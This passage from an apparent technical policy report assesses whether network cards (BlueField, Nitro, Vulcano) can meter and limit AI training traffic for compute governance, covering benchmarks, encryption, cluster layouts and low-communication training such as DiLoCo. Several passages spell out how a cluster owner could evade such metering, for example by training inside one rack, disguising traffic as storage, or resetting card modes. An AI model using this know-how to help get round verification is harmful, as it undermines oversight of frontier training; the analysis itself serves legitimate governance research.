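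Vendors say this hardware keeps up with the link, but Cisco's announcement of its 400 Gb/s firewall gives no packet size, number of rules or test results. Depending on packet size, 400 Gb/s could mean 12 million packets per second or 595 million.

Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor (2025) tested the embedded switch independently in *XenoFlow*. They used a BlueField-3 with two 100 Gb/s ports and wrote two rules that spread incoming requests across two servers. The card handled at most 96.7 million small packets per second, about 65% of what one port can carry, and dropped the rest. It came close to 100 Gb/s only with payloads above 1,024 bytes. They calculated bandwidth from the bytes inside the packets, so the gaps between frames may explain part of the shortfall at medium packet sizes.

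This test is the most relevant to metering because the card counted packets and bytes for each rule while forwarding traffic. To the researchers' knowledge, the 400 Gb/s version of the card has the same packet-processing cores. If so, 96.7 million packets per second is about eight times the rate needed to fill a 400 Gb/s link with 4,096-byte payloads in one direction, and four times the rate needed in both.

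The margin would be much smaller at 800 Gb/s. With large payloads in both directions, a card would have to handle 48 million packets per second, about half of the measured peak. With 1,024-byte payloads, it would have to handle 89 million in one direction alone. BlueField-4 and the SuperNICs it manages are newer chips and may well be faster, so these figures are requirements for an 800 Gb/s card rather than estimates of its performance.

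The test also used only two rules, while the reconstructed scheme would need about 20,000 counters per server in a cluster of 10,000 servers. The card should be able to store that many, since Chang and colleagues cite a driver limit of 8 million rules. But it also uses its tables for routing, tenant isolation and other services, and the test doesn't show how fast it can search 20,000 busy rules.

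Software would also have to read the counters. In *SCENIC*, the open-source card, hardware similarly tracks traffic, and Arm cores periodically read the statistics and set rate limits. Ramhorst and colleagues measured about 0.3 microseconds for one access from the Arm cores to the hardware. At that speed, software could read 20,000 counters one at a time in about 6 milliseconds, fast enough for a check every second. BlueField's delay may be different.

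A faulty setup can slow traffic far more than the counting does. In an early version of their test, Schrötter and colleagues found that the card was unexpectedly sending packets to an Arm core, which limited traffic to about 1 Gb/s. They fixed it by changing a setting in the card's virtual switch. A governance policy with the same mistake would nearly halt a training run, even if it permitted all of the run's traffic.

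An owner might try to overwhelm the meter with tiny packets. This wouldn't hide any transfers if the card has to process each packet before forwarding it, because packets beyond its capacity would never reach their destination. It could work against a meter that only receives copies, since the originals could get through while the card dropped some of the copies. Counting should therefore be done by the hardware that forwards the traffic.

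The same division of labour should suit Intel's and AMD's cards. Both pair Arm cores with a programmable packet pipeline, and the pipeline in AMD's Salina has 232 processing units. Chang and colleagues modelled BlueField-3 because researchers have benchmarked it extensively. The BlueField-3 results are only a rough guide to the other two cards, whose pipelines have different designs.

### Filtering in software on the card

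A regulator may want rules that the hardware tables can't express, which would mean running software on the card's Arm cores. In *Faster Packet Filtering on BlueField-3 Arm Cores with VPP’s Native RDMA Driver*, Denys Haryachyy (2026) measured how quickly those cores can filter packets. He ran VPP, an open-source packet-processing program, with 12 worker threads on the card's 16 cores. A separate machine flooded one 100 Gb/s port with packets that VPP was configured to drop.

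With 64-byte packets, VPP dropped 86.0 million per second using one driver and 58.7 million using another. The faster driver reached the port's full speed with frames of 128 bytes or more, and the slower one with frames of 256 bytes or more. Each result is the median of three 15-second trials, which agreed within 1%. Both drivers were tested with the same cores, filter and traffic, so the 46.5% improvement came from how the software collects packets from the network hardware.

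These are good results for software. Even the slower driver handled more packets per second than an 800 Gb/s link carries in both directions with 4,096-byte payloads. But the test leaves out most of what a training cluster would need:

- **Forwarding.** VPP discarded every packet that matched the rule, so it never had to send one on.
- **RDMA traffic.** The faster driver is called an RDMA driver because it uses RDMA programming tools to reach the card's queues. The test traffic was an ordinary packet flood, with no gradients moving between GPUs.
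- **Payload processing.** The filter did not hash or encrypt anything.
- **Higher speeds.** One port ran at 100 Gb/s, a quarter of 400 Gb/s and an eighth of 800 Gb/s.

Forwarding packets can be much slower than discarding them. Kozlyuk (2026), in *Using DPDK on embedded RISC-V cores of a NIC*, tested BlueField-3's data-path accelerator, a separate set of small programmable cores closer to the network port. With 64-byte packets and no packet loss, these cores could discard up to 65.9 million packets per second, but could forward only 37.5 million to the host or send 40.4 million back out to the network. The discard rate peaked with 32 cores and fell to 40 million with 128. The Arm cores have a different design, so forwarding could slow them by more or less than this.

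Large packets also strain the Arm cores' memory. Chang and colleagues measured a read speed of 610 Gb/s. Software that received a full 400 Gb/s stream into memory and sent it out again would need 800 Gb/s of memory bandwidth, half for writes and half for reads. Keeping packets in the processor's cache could avoid some of this memory traffic, but the shared cache holds only 16 megabytes, which a 400 Gb/s link fills in about a third of a millisecond.

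The accelerator's small cores have even less memory to work with. In the model by Chang and colleagues, the cores' memory bandwidth is 200 Gb/s when their working data fits in a 1.5-megabyte cache and 8 Gb/s when it doesn't. Kozlyuk found that a list of 4,096 filtering rules takes up 2 megabytes, so a long list of permitted machines would be too large for the cache.

The better design is to let the hardware handle almost everything and send only unusual packets to software. Chang and colleagues call this sifting. In their example, which detects floods of malicious traffic, 99.99% of packets stay in the embedded switch. They have not yet confirmed the model's predictions on a real card. A metering scheme could work similarly, with the Arm cores reading totals and investigating unexpected connections but not processing the gradients.

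### Encrypting and hashing every byte

The reconstructed scheme relies on encryption to tie each address to a permitted machine. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication, so the card or another device has to add them. The paper's design encrypts traffic in a programmable switch, which would leave the cable between the server and the switch unprotected.

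The host's processor is too slow to encrypt traffic at 400 or 800 Gb/s. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) found that 16 server cores could encrypt about 3.6 gigabytes per second (29 Gb/s), even with very large transfers. They then built encryption into an FPGA-based RDMA card, which encrypted a full 100 Gb/s stream and added only 25 nanoseconds of delay.

The experiment shows that encryption can run in the path of RDMA traffic without slowing it noticeably. However, the card used ECB, a simple AES mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and can't detect tampering. A governance scheme would need a stronger mode such as AES-GCM, which also attaches a tag that exposes changes to the data.

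BlueField-3 has AES-GCM hardware, and NVIDIA lists support for several network encryption standards, including IPsec. In a presentation, NVIDIA claims the card accelerates IPsec four times as much as the previous generation did. Kfoury and colleagues cite an earlier BlueField test in which hardware IPsec was ten times faster than software. Neither ratio shows whether BlueField-3 can encrypt 400 Gb/s.

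Heer and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that BlueField's encryption hardware can't use the card's full network bandwidth, based on their initial research and an earlier paper. The earlier paper tested BlueField-2, so it is weak evidence about BlueField-3 and none about BlueField-4.

In *TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the Arm cores sent data to BlueField-3's AES-GCM engine and waited for the result. One core could request about 4 million operations per second, each taking less than two microseconds. If that rate held for 4,096-byte payloads, one core could encrypt about 131 Gb/s. But TurboRetry uses the engine for short tokens that protect servers against floods of connection requests, and the engine may reach its limit before several cores together reach 400 Gb/s. Encrypting packets as they pass through the network hardware would avoid sending them through the Arm cores.

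Hashing is harder on BlueField-3 than on BlueField-2. A card might hash payloads so that the owner could later prove what it had sent, as in the schemes for network taps. NVIDIA's *DOCA SHA* says that BlueField-3 doesn't support the company's hashing library because, unlike BlueField-2, it has no engine for SHA, the standard family of hash functions. So a newer card can be worse at a governance task that its customers rarely need.

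Without a hashing engine, the 16 Arm cores would have to hash 50 gigabytes per second to keep up with a 400 Gb/s link. Each core would have to hash about 3.1 gigabytes per second, or 1.5 bytes per clock cycle, with no time left for other work. The memory limit also applies. Hashing all the traffic looks impractical on this card, and AES-GCM tags can't replace the hashes. Anyone who holds the key can construct different data with the same tag, so an owner who obtained the key could change the record afterwards.

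The card could hash a random sample instead, as the verifier's taps would on internal links. Sampling one packet in 1,000 from a 400 Gb/s link would mean hashing about 12,000 packets, or 49 megabytes, per second. For full coverage, Cankaya proposes a separate FPGA and says that mid-range models can hash 800 Gb/s. A card maker could also add a hashing engine to a future DPU, but a verifier couldn't add one to cards already installed.

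### Interpreting the contents

Heer and colleagues also tested a small neural network that inspects RDMA payloads on their FPGA card. They trained it to separate malicious programs from ordinary files such as images, text and spreadsheets. It detected 97.8% of packets that contained only malicious code and 89.4% of cases where the code was part of a larger message. The inspection ran alongside normal packet processing at 100 Gb/s and did not slow it down.

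This shows that a card can classify contents at high speed if its hardware suits the task. Distinguishing gradients from other long lists of numbers is a different problem, especially if the owner disguises the gradients. If the AI chip encrypted the data, the card could not read it.

BlueField-3 is less suited to this work than an FPGA. It has hardware engines for decompression, encryption and text pattern searches, according to *DPKernels* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The decompression engine reached 92.9 Gb/s in their test, but none of the engines analyses gradients. The programmable cores nearest the network port can't take in all the traffic from a 400 Gb/s link either. Chang and colleagues measured only 44 Gb/s from the embedded switch into those cores' own memory, about a ninth of the link's speed. Software on BlueField-3 could analyse samples of a training run's traffic, but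 not all of it.

### What small delays do to training

A card can keep up with the link and still slow training by delaying each packet. The slowdown depends on how much data the servers exchange at a time.

Suppose 256 servers combine a 20-gigabyte gradient by passing pieces around a ring. This takes 510 rounds, and in each round every server sends 78 megabytes to its neighbour. At 400 Gb/s, a round takes about 1.6 milliseconds and the whole exchange about 0.8 seconds. If the cards add 5.2 microseconds to each round, the exchange takes 2.7 milliseconds longer, or about 0.3%.

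If the servers combine only 1 megabyte, all the rounds together need 40 microseconds of transmission time, but the cards still add 2.7 milliseconds of delay. Software would normally choose a method with fewer rounds for such a small exchange. In one method, pairs of servers swap smaller and smaller pieces and then reassemble the totals, which takes 16 rounds. Transmission still takes about 40 microseconds, and the cards would add 83 microseconds, about twice the transmission time. The delay therefore slows small, frequent exchanges most, which is one reason engineers keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network.

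Schrötter and colleagues measured a delay of 5.2 microseconds for their load balancer. This probably overstates the delay from metering, because their packets had to detour through another server's card. In a training cluster, the packets already pass through the card, and a counter would add only a little work. Sending packets to the Arm cores would add more. According to Wu and colleagues, the card's internal PCIe switch adds about 500 nanoseconds before any software runs.

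Irregular delays can be worse than steady ones because the servers wait for the slowest. If each card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pausing for a few milliseconds during a training step, a single card will rarely cause a delay, but in a cluster of 10,000 cards at least one will pause in about 63% of steps. A card whose average delay looks harmless in a test of two servers could therefore cause serious problems in a large cluster. Schrötter and colleagues found that delays stayed nearly constant until traffic approached the card's limit, which is encouraging, but they tested only a few machines.

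Tests of collective operations, in which many machines combine or share data, would be more informative. Ramhorst and colleagues tested two such operations on four machines. The first sends data from one machine to all the others, and the second collects data from all of them. Their card performed about as well as a commercial card with standard software. They didn't compare results with metering on and off, and neither operation adds up gradients and returns the total to every machine, as training does.

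### What is feasible now

Counting and header filtering are very probably feasible at 400 Gb/s for normal training traffic, as long as they run in the hardware tables. Schrötter and colleagues measured a packet rate well above what this traffic needs, although they tested 100 Gb/s ports. Both jobs are likely to be feasible at 800 Gb/s too, since the newer cards need to handle only 24 million large packets per second in each direction, but the BlueField-3 results can't confirm this.

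Encryption works at 100 Gb/s on an experimental card and is plausible at 400 and 800 Gb/s in dedicated hardware. Anyone designing a scheme that relies on encryption shouldn't assume it will run at full speed until someone has measured it on the cards the scheme would use. BlueField-3 can hash or interpret samples of the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link, but not all of it. Hashing or interpreting all the traffic at 800 Gb/s would take hardware designed for that purpose.

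A real training job on at least several dozen servers, run once with 400 Gb/s cards and once with 800 Gb/s cards, would settle most of the remaining doubt. Engineers would first run the job without governance rules, then add 20,000 active counters per server, then rate limits, and finally encryption. They would time every training step and note the slowest, then repeat the job with smaller packets and while the rules are being changed. Separate counters on the switches would show whether the cards had missed any bytes.

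## How much AI compute and traffic such cards cover

A card that can count traffic at full speed helps a verifier only if it sits on the network that carries gradients. Many AI clusters now have DPUs, but in published designs they mostly sit on the network for storage and outside traffic, while simpler cards carry the gradients. Much training traffic never reaches a network card because it stays inside one rack or pod.

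### Where NVIDIA puts its DPUs

NVIDIA publishes reference designs, detailed cluster plans that customers can copy or adapt. They are good evidence of the usual layout, although large operators often build something different.

The standard design for the Hopper generation lists no DPUs. It gives each eight-GPU server eight ConnectX-7 cards for gradients and two more for storage and management (NVIDIA, 2023). The ConnectX-7 is an ordinary network card without its own operating system.

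The Blackwell generation added DPUs for storage and management traffic, not for gradients. A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, which are servers that slide into the rack. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, each tray has four ConnectX-7 cards for traffic between racks and two BlueField-3 DPUs for storage and management. The later GB300 has four ConnectX-8 SuperNICs and one BlueField-3 per tray, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. Cisco uses the same split in its own GB300 design.

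In the Rubin generation, how much traffic these cards cover depends on which network the customer buys. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 144 ConnectX-9 cards and 18 BlueField-4 DPUs per rack, and both types support InfiniBand and Ethernet. Astra lets the BlueField-4 control training traffic on Ethernet but not on InfiniBand. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for a smaller Rubin server with eight GPUs, sends gradients over InfiniBand and connects the BlueField-4 only to the Ethernet side.

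The number of DPUs sold is therefore a poor guide to coverage. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 36 BlueField-3 cards per rack, or one for every two GPUs. A million GPUs in such racks would come with 500,000 DPUs, none of them on the network that carries gradients. A million GPUs in Vera Rubin racks would come with 250,000 DPUs, but on Ethernet these could manage all two million ConnectX-9 cards. An estimate based on shipments would show coverage halving when it could have increased.

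### BlueField cards with inactive processors

xAI's Colossus training cluster in Memphis appears to reverse the usual layout. Lockwood lists eight BlueField-3 cards per server on the back-end network and one ConnectX-7 on the front end. With one back-end card for each of its more than 100,000 H100 GPUs, the cluster would have over 100,000 BlueField-3 cards carrying gradients.

The cards in Colossus are probably not working as DPUs. TechSpot's *Elon Musk AI supercomputer utilizes proprietary Nvidia networking* identifies them as BlueField-3 SuperNICs, which ship in NIC mode according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*. In that mode, the Arm cores are inactive and the card behaves like a ConnectX adapter. Ramhorst and colleagues call commercial SmartNICs "the backbone of modern ML systems", but that description fits clusters like Colossus only if cards with inactive Arm cores count as SmartNICs.

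An operator can switch BlueField-3 SuperNICs to DPU mode or zero-trust mode, according to NVIDIA's documentation, with a reset and preferably a full power cycle. NVIDIA's *Supported Interfaces* lists eight Arm cores for one SuperNIC model, the B3140H, half as many as the BlueField-3 had in the packet-filtering tests described earlier. But a meter that counts in hardware would use little of the cores' capacity. The operator of a cluster like Colossus might therefore get a DPU on every back-end link without buying new cards.

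NVIDIA says that NIC mode uses less power, improves network performance and takes up less of the host's memory than DPU mode. Nobody appears to have published a test of what a large training run would lose by switching to DPU mode. By default, an administrator on the host can return a card to NIC mode with one command. Zero-trust mode blocks that route, but the owner can still change the mode through the card's own operating system.

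### AWS, AMD and other operators

AWS is the clearest case of a large operator whose own cards carry gradients. Training software exchanges data between servers through AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network interface. *A Cloud-Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC*, an Amazon paper, explains that the protocol behind EFA runs in AWS's Nitro card, splits a transfer across many network paths and avoids overloaded ones. The blog Perspectives also describes EFA as using the Nitro card's network functions.

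AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* describes this arrangement for Blackwell. A 72-GPU rack has up to 28.8 terabits per second (Tb/s) of EFA bandwidth. In an eight-GPU B300 server, EFA supplies 6.4 Tb/s and ordinary networking another 0.3 Tb/s, so a meter covering only ordinary networking would miss about 95% of the combined bandwidth.

It is less certain whose cards are in AWS's newest racks. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced on 1 December that customers could rent Vera Rubin systems. A secondhand summary, AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), lists 115.2 Tb/s of EFA bandwidth per rack. The 144 ConnectX-9 cards in NVIDIA's own version supply the same bandwidth, so the figure doesn't show whose cards AWS uses. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs* reports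 that the companies are working together on NVIDIA's Spectrum networking for large training clusters. AWS may still use Nitro to carry gradients, but a verifier would need to check each product.

AMD's Helios rack follows the usual division, with a Salina DPU at the front end and Vulcano cards between racks. The Vulcano is more programmable than an ordinary card. AMD says its network cards can support new protocols through software, which suggests that developers could add counters. AMD does not describe a separate operating system on the Vulcano that could run a verifier's software. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* reports that deployments begin in the second half of 2026, so few Helios racks can be in use yet.

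The evidence for Microsoft and Meta is thinner. Ramhorst and colleagues cite Microsoft's AccelNet as a large SmartNIC deployment, but it serves the general cloud network, so it provides little evidence about the cards that carry gradients. AMD also reports that Microsoft saves processor cores by using AMD DPUs in load-balancing appliances. These are separate machines that spread incoming requests over many servers, so they wouldn't meter a training run. Meta's two research clusters, described earlier, send gradients over a separate InfiniBand network, but that doesn't show which cards they use.

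Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, exchange most of their training data over direct links within a pod. Google develops IPUs with Intel, but that partnership doesn't establish which card each TPU server uses.

| Cluster | Gradients between servers or racks | Storage and outside traffic |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper design | Ordinary card | Ordinary card |
| xAI Colossus | SuperNIC, probably with inactive cores | Ordinary card |
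| NVIDIA GB200 design | Ordinary card | DPU |
| NVIDIA GB300 design | SuperNIC | DPU |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | SuperNIC, managed by a DPU on Ethernet | DPU |
| NVIDIA Rubin eight-GPU design | SuperNIC on InfiniBand | DPU |
| AMD Helios | Programmable AI network card | DPU |
| AWS with EFA | Nitro card; unconfirmed for Vera Rubin | Nitro card |
| Google TPU pods | Direct links within a pod; card between pods unclear | Unclear |
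| Microsoft | Unclear | SmartNICs in the general cloud; unclear for AI clusters |
| Meta research clusters | InfiniBand, card type unclear | Ethernet, card type unclear |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Network interfaces on the AI chips | Huawei's own cloud card |
| Alibaba 128-chip server | Alibaba's own cards, exact role unclear | Alibaba's CIPU |

The pattern holds for NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin designs and for AMD. AWS is the main exception. Colossus is nominally an exception but mostly follows the pattern.

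### Traffic that stays inside a rack or pod

Even a DPU on every scale-out link would miss the traffic on scale-up links. In a GB300 rack, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, so it can send 7.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). Its ConnectX-8 card can send another 0.8 Tb/s, which is 10% of the combined 8 Tb/s. The same calculation gives 10% for an H100 server and a Vera Rubin rack, 5% for a GB200 rack and 14% for Helios.

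Those are shares of capacity, and the share of actual traffic can be much lower. Suppose many 72-GPU racks train one model, and every GPU starts a step with its own 72-gigabyte gradient. The software would usually combine the gradients in three stages, as in the earlier eight-server example:

1. The GPUs in each rack add up their gradients. Each GPU sends 71 gigabytes over NVLink and finishes with a different one-gigabyte piece of the rack's total.
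2. Each GPU combines its piece with the matching pieces from the other racks, which takes about 2 gigabytes of sending through its network cards.
3. The GPUs in each rack share the finished pieces, and each sends another 71 gigabytes over NVLink.

The cards carry 2 of the 144 gigabytes each GPU sends, or about 1.4%. If the scale-up network joined eight GPUs, as in a Hopper server, the cards would carry 18 gigabytes, or 12.5%. With many racks or servers, their share is roughly one divided by the number of chips on each scale-up network.

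The cards' share of traffic will differ in real training runs. Tensor parallelism lowers it by adding traffic inside the rack, while splitting a model's layers across racks raises it by adding traffic between racks. Switches that add gradients in transit also change how much each GPU has to send.

For a verifier, though, the 1.4% of traffic that crosses between racks is the most informative part, because without those 2 gigabytes per GPU the racks would be training separate models. Together, the 72 GPUs in one rack send about 144 gigabytes to other racks at every step, enough for a meter to detect easily. Low-bandwidth training methods can shrink that figure. With ordinary methods, cards on every scale-out link would detect any training job that spans racks, even though they carry very little of its traffic, but they would miss a job that fits inside one rack.

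A verifier's optical splitters would miss this traffic too, because the links inside racks like the NVL72 are copper. According to Cankaya, tapping copper would require either a modified switch chip or a device that receives and resends the signal. Cankaya expects both to be costly and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Scale-up networks are also growing, and Cankaya expects one with 576 GPUs.

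### What size of training job fits inside one unit

How much computation a unit can do in 100 days gives a rough answer. The table assumes that training runs at 40% of the hardware's peak speed with 8-bit numbers (FP8), a format many developers now use for much of the arithmetic. The Hopper figure is half of NVIDIA's advertised peak, which depends on skipping zeros in a way that is seldom possible in training.

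| Unit | Chips | Peak FP8 speed, operations per second | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 50 years |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 1.26 × 10^18 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 7.5 months |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 4.25 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 week |

The last column uses 10^25 operations because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. One Vera Rubin rack could exceed that threshold in under eight months without sending any gradients through a network card. With 4-bit numbers, which NVIDIA rates at twice the speed, it might take less than four months, if the model still trained well.

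In about 75 days, a single Vera Rubin rack could do as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

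The rack would also have enough memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the model, its gradients and the optimiser state, or 10.7 terabytes for a model of this size. The rack's GPUs have 20.7 terabytes, which leaves room for intermediate results.

The DPU on the storage network might also miss such a job. Training data have to come in, but checkpoints, which usually go out, could stay on the rack's own drives. AWS lists up to 405 terabytes of local storage for a GB200 rack. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's training data would take up 59 terabytes, leaving room for about 30 full checkpoints. The DPU would count the data coming in and, much later, a finished model of roughly a terabyte going out. Both transfers could pass for ordinary storage traffic, and there might be no sign of the 75 days of training between them.

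Larger runs can't bypass the cards this way on NVIDIA's current racks. A run of 10^26 operations would need 23 Vera Rubin racks to finish in 100 days, and those racks would have to exchange gradients through their cards. Amazon's own chips have a similar limit, because its Trn2 UltraServer joins only 64 Trainium2 chips over its scale-up network.

One Ironwood TPU pod, however, could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 68 days, by the table's estimate. Cankaya likewise warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside a pod of more than 9,000 accelerators. Network cards, however capable, would then be the wrong place to meter or limit the run. A verifier would need access to the links inside the pod, or evidence from the chips, the power supply or the storage network.

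### Coverage by type of cluster

These estimates concern traffic between servers or racks, because a verifier could use it to find large training jobs. A card "covers" traffic if it has active processors of its own and either carries the traffic or controls the cards that do. Coverage means only that the hardware is in the right place, not that a verifier could trust it.

| Type of cluster | Estimated coverage | Main uncertainty |
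|---|---|---|
| AWS with EFA, through Blackwell | Nearly all | Few published details for individual products |
| AWS Vera Rubin | Probably most | Which card carries EFA traffic |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin on Ethernet | Up to all, if the operator uses Astra | How many operators use it |
| NVIDIA Rubin on InfiniBand | Close to none | Custom designs |
| NVIDIA Hopper, GB200 and GB300 reference designs | Close to none | Operators that chose other cards |
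| Back ends with BlueField-3 SuperNICs | Probably close to none; up to all after a change of mode | Current settings and the effect on performance |
| AMD Helios | Unclear, although programmable cards carry all of it | Whether Vulcano can run independent software |
| Google TPU pods | None inside a pod | The cards used between pods |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Close to none | Later versions |
| Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba | Unknown | The cards on each network |

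Calculating a worldwide percentage would require the number of chips in each row, which operators rarely publish. AWS could account for a large part of the covered total. Haranas reports that, according to its chief executive, AWS has the world's largest fleet of NVIDIA GPUs and will add two million more over the next two years. AWS's share can't be calculated from those claims without the size of its existing fleet and of everyone else's. Outside AWS, active DPUs probably cover only a small part of the gradient traffic in clusters built before the Rubin generation. Coverage could rise quickly as operators install Vera Rubin, but only where they choose Ethernet and turn Astra on.

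An inventory from each large operator would remove much of the uncertainty. It would list the number of AI chips, the size of each scale-up network, the card on every port, and whether the scale-out network uses InfiniBand or Ethernet. It would also need the operating mode of each BlueField card, which NVIDIA's tools can read with one query per card. To estimate how much training traffic crosses the cards, researchers would also need byte counts from both the scale-up links and the network cards during the same large training runs. They would need these counts from at least one system with eight-GPU servers and one with 72-GPU racks.

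## Whether limiting traffic still limits training

Even cards on every link between racks can restrain training only if it needs more traffic than they allow. Ordinary training needs a great deal of traffic, but since 2023 machine-learning researchers have developed methods that need far less, mainly so that companies can pool chips in data centres that are far apart.

### The traffic of ordinary training

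In data-parallel training, which the earlier examples used, copies of a model process different training data and combine their gradients at every step. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the minimum traffic this requires. With *N* copies of a model that has *P* parameters, each copy must receive 2*P*(*N* − 1)/*N* numbers per step, which approaches 2*P* as *N* grows. The factor of two arises because the software first collects partial sums and then sends back the totals. Each copy therefore receives about 2*P* times the number of bytes per parameter at each step. Switches that add gradients in transit can roughly halve this traffic.

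In a training run with 20 copies of a 72-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, each gradient is 144 gigabytes, and each copy sends and receives about 274 gigabytes per step. That would take 5.5 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link and more than four and a half minutes over an 8 Gb/s link. If the computing for each step took 40 seconds, chips behind the slower link would be idle almost 90% of the time.

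### How DiLoCo reduces it

Local SGD (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method) lets each copy of the model take many steps alone before the copies average their parameters. Averaging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. If the copies drift too far apart between averages, the result can be a poor model even when each copy is good.

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) adds a second stage. All copies start from the same parameters, and each trains on its own data for a set number of steps. Each copy uses an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, which is usually the standard AdamW. It then subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The copies average these differences, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model.

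Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two copies move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimiser has momentum, so it also carries over part of the earlier updates. If those updates lowered the parameter too, it will move further in that direction.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 but used 500 times as much communication.

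The original method still sent a whole model's worth of data at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments and exchanged them in turn. They also let the chips keep training while updates travelled, and shortened each number in the updates to four bits. In their simulations, models with 1 to 100 billion parameters needed links of 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 Gb/s for ordinary training. In real runs, quality was similar to that of ordinary training, but those runs used two copies of the model and at most 4 billion parameters.

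### The 2026 results

Google's next version of DiLoCo lets each copy of the model run at its own speed and exchange fragments with a central server. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared training with eight copies to ordinary training at several model sizes. With eight copies, the 5-billion and 9-billion-parameter models scored 0.3 and 0.2 points higher on text tests, but 2.1 and 0.9 points lower on image tests.

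In a simulation of the 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, the bandwidth needed to spend 95% of the time computing fell about 236-fold, from 198 to 0.84 Gb/s. The number of bytes sent falls only about 96-fold, with a factor of 24 from sending one of 24 fragments per step and a factor of four from using four-bit numbers. The rest of the bandwidth reduction comes from giving each transfer more time, which would help an owner get under a speed limit but wouldn't lower a byte count.

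Google also tried the method on real long-distance links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation. The full paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had arranged the extra bandwidth that ordinary training would need.

The largest run trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants earning rewards for contributing computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant had at least eight GPUs and sent an update every 30 steps, with up to 20 participants contributing per round. From each block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only the 64 largest, at two bits each plus their positions, which made the updates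 146 times smaller than uncompressed 32-bit ones. The participant kept the remainder and added it to its next update, a technique called error feedback.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. LLM360 K2 and Llama 2 70B, which are similar in size but were trained on more text in ordinary clusters, scored 65.5% and 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and the other two scored 82.9% and 84.3%. The three models had different training data and recipes, so the scores can't isolate the method's effect on performance. Covenant-72B's training run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

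The real connections were probably faster than the limits Lidin and colleagues report, which are 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. They also report an average of 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing. But their compression figures imply that each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and downloaded up to 37 gigabytes of other participants' updates, and downloading 37 gigabytes at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes.

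### What more copies cost

All these large runs used 20 copies or fewer at a time. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derives scaling laws for DiLoCo, formulas that predict its results at larger sizes. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that adding copies without adding data makes the model worse, though less so for larger models.

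Belilovsky and colleagues measured the effect on a 512-million-parameter model with four optimisers. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, and every run used the same amount of data. The table gives the loss on unseen text (lower is better).

| Optimiser | Ordinary training | 8 copies | 32 copies | 96 copies | Increase at 96 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
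| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

A 12% increase is very large. The same researchers trained a 178-million-parameter model the ordinary way with AdamW and reached a loss of 2.880 with about an eighth of the computation. The 96-copy run with AdamW did worse, so splitting it up wasted most of its computation. With SPlus, 96 copies came within 1% of ordinary AdamW training. A software change removed most of the penalty, so a verifier can't count on it lasting.

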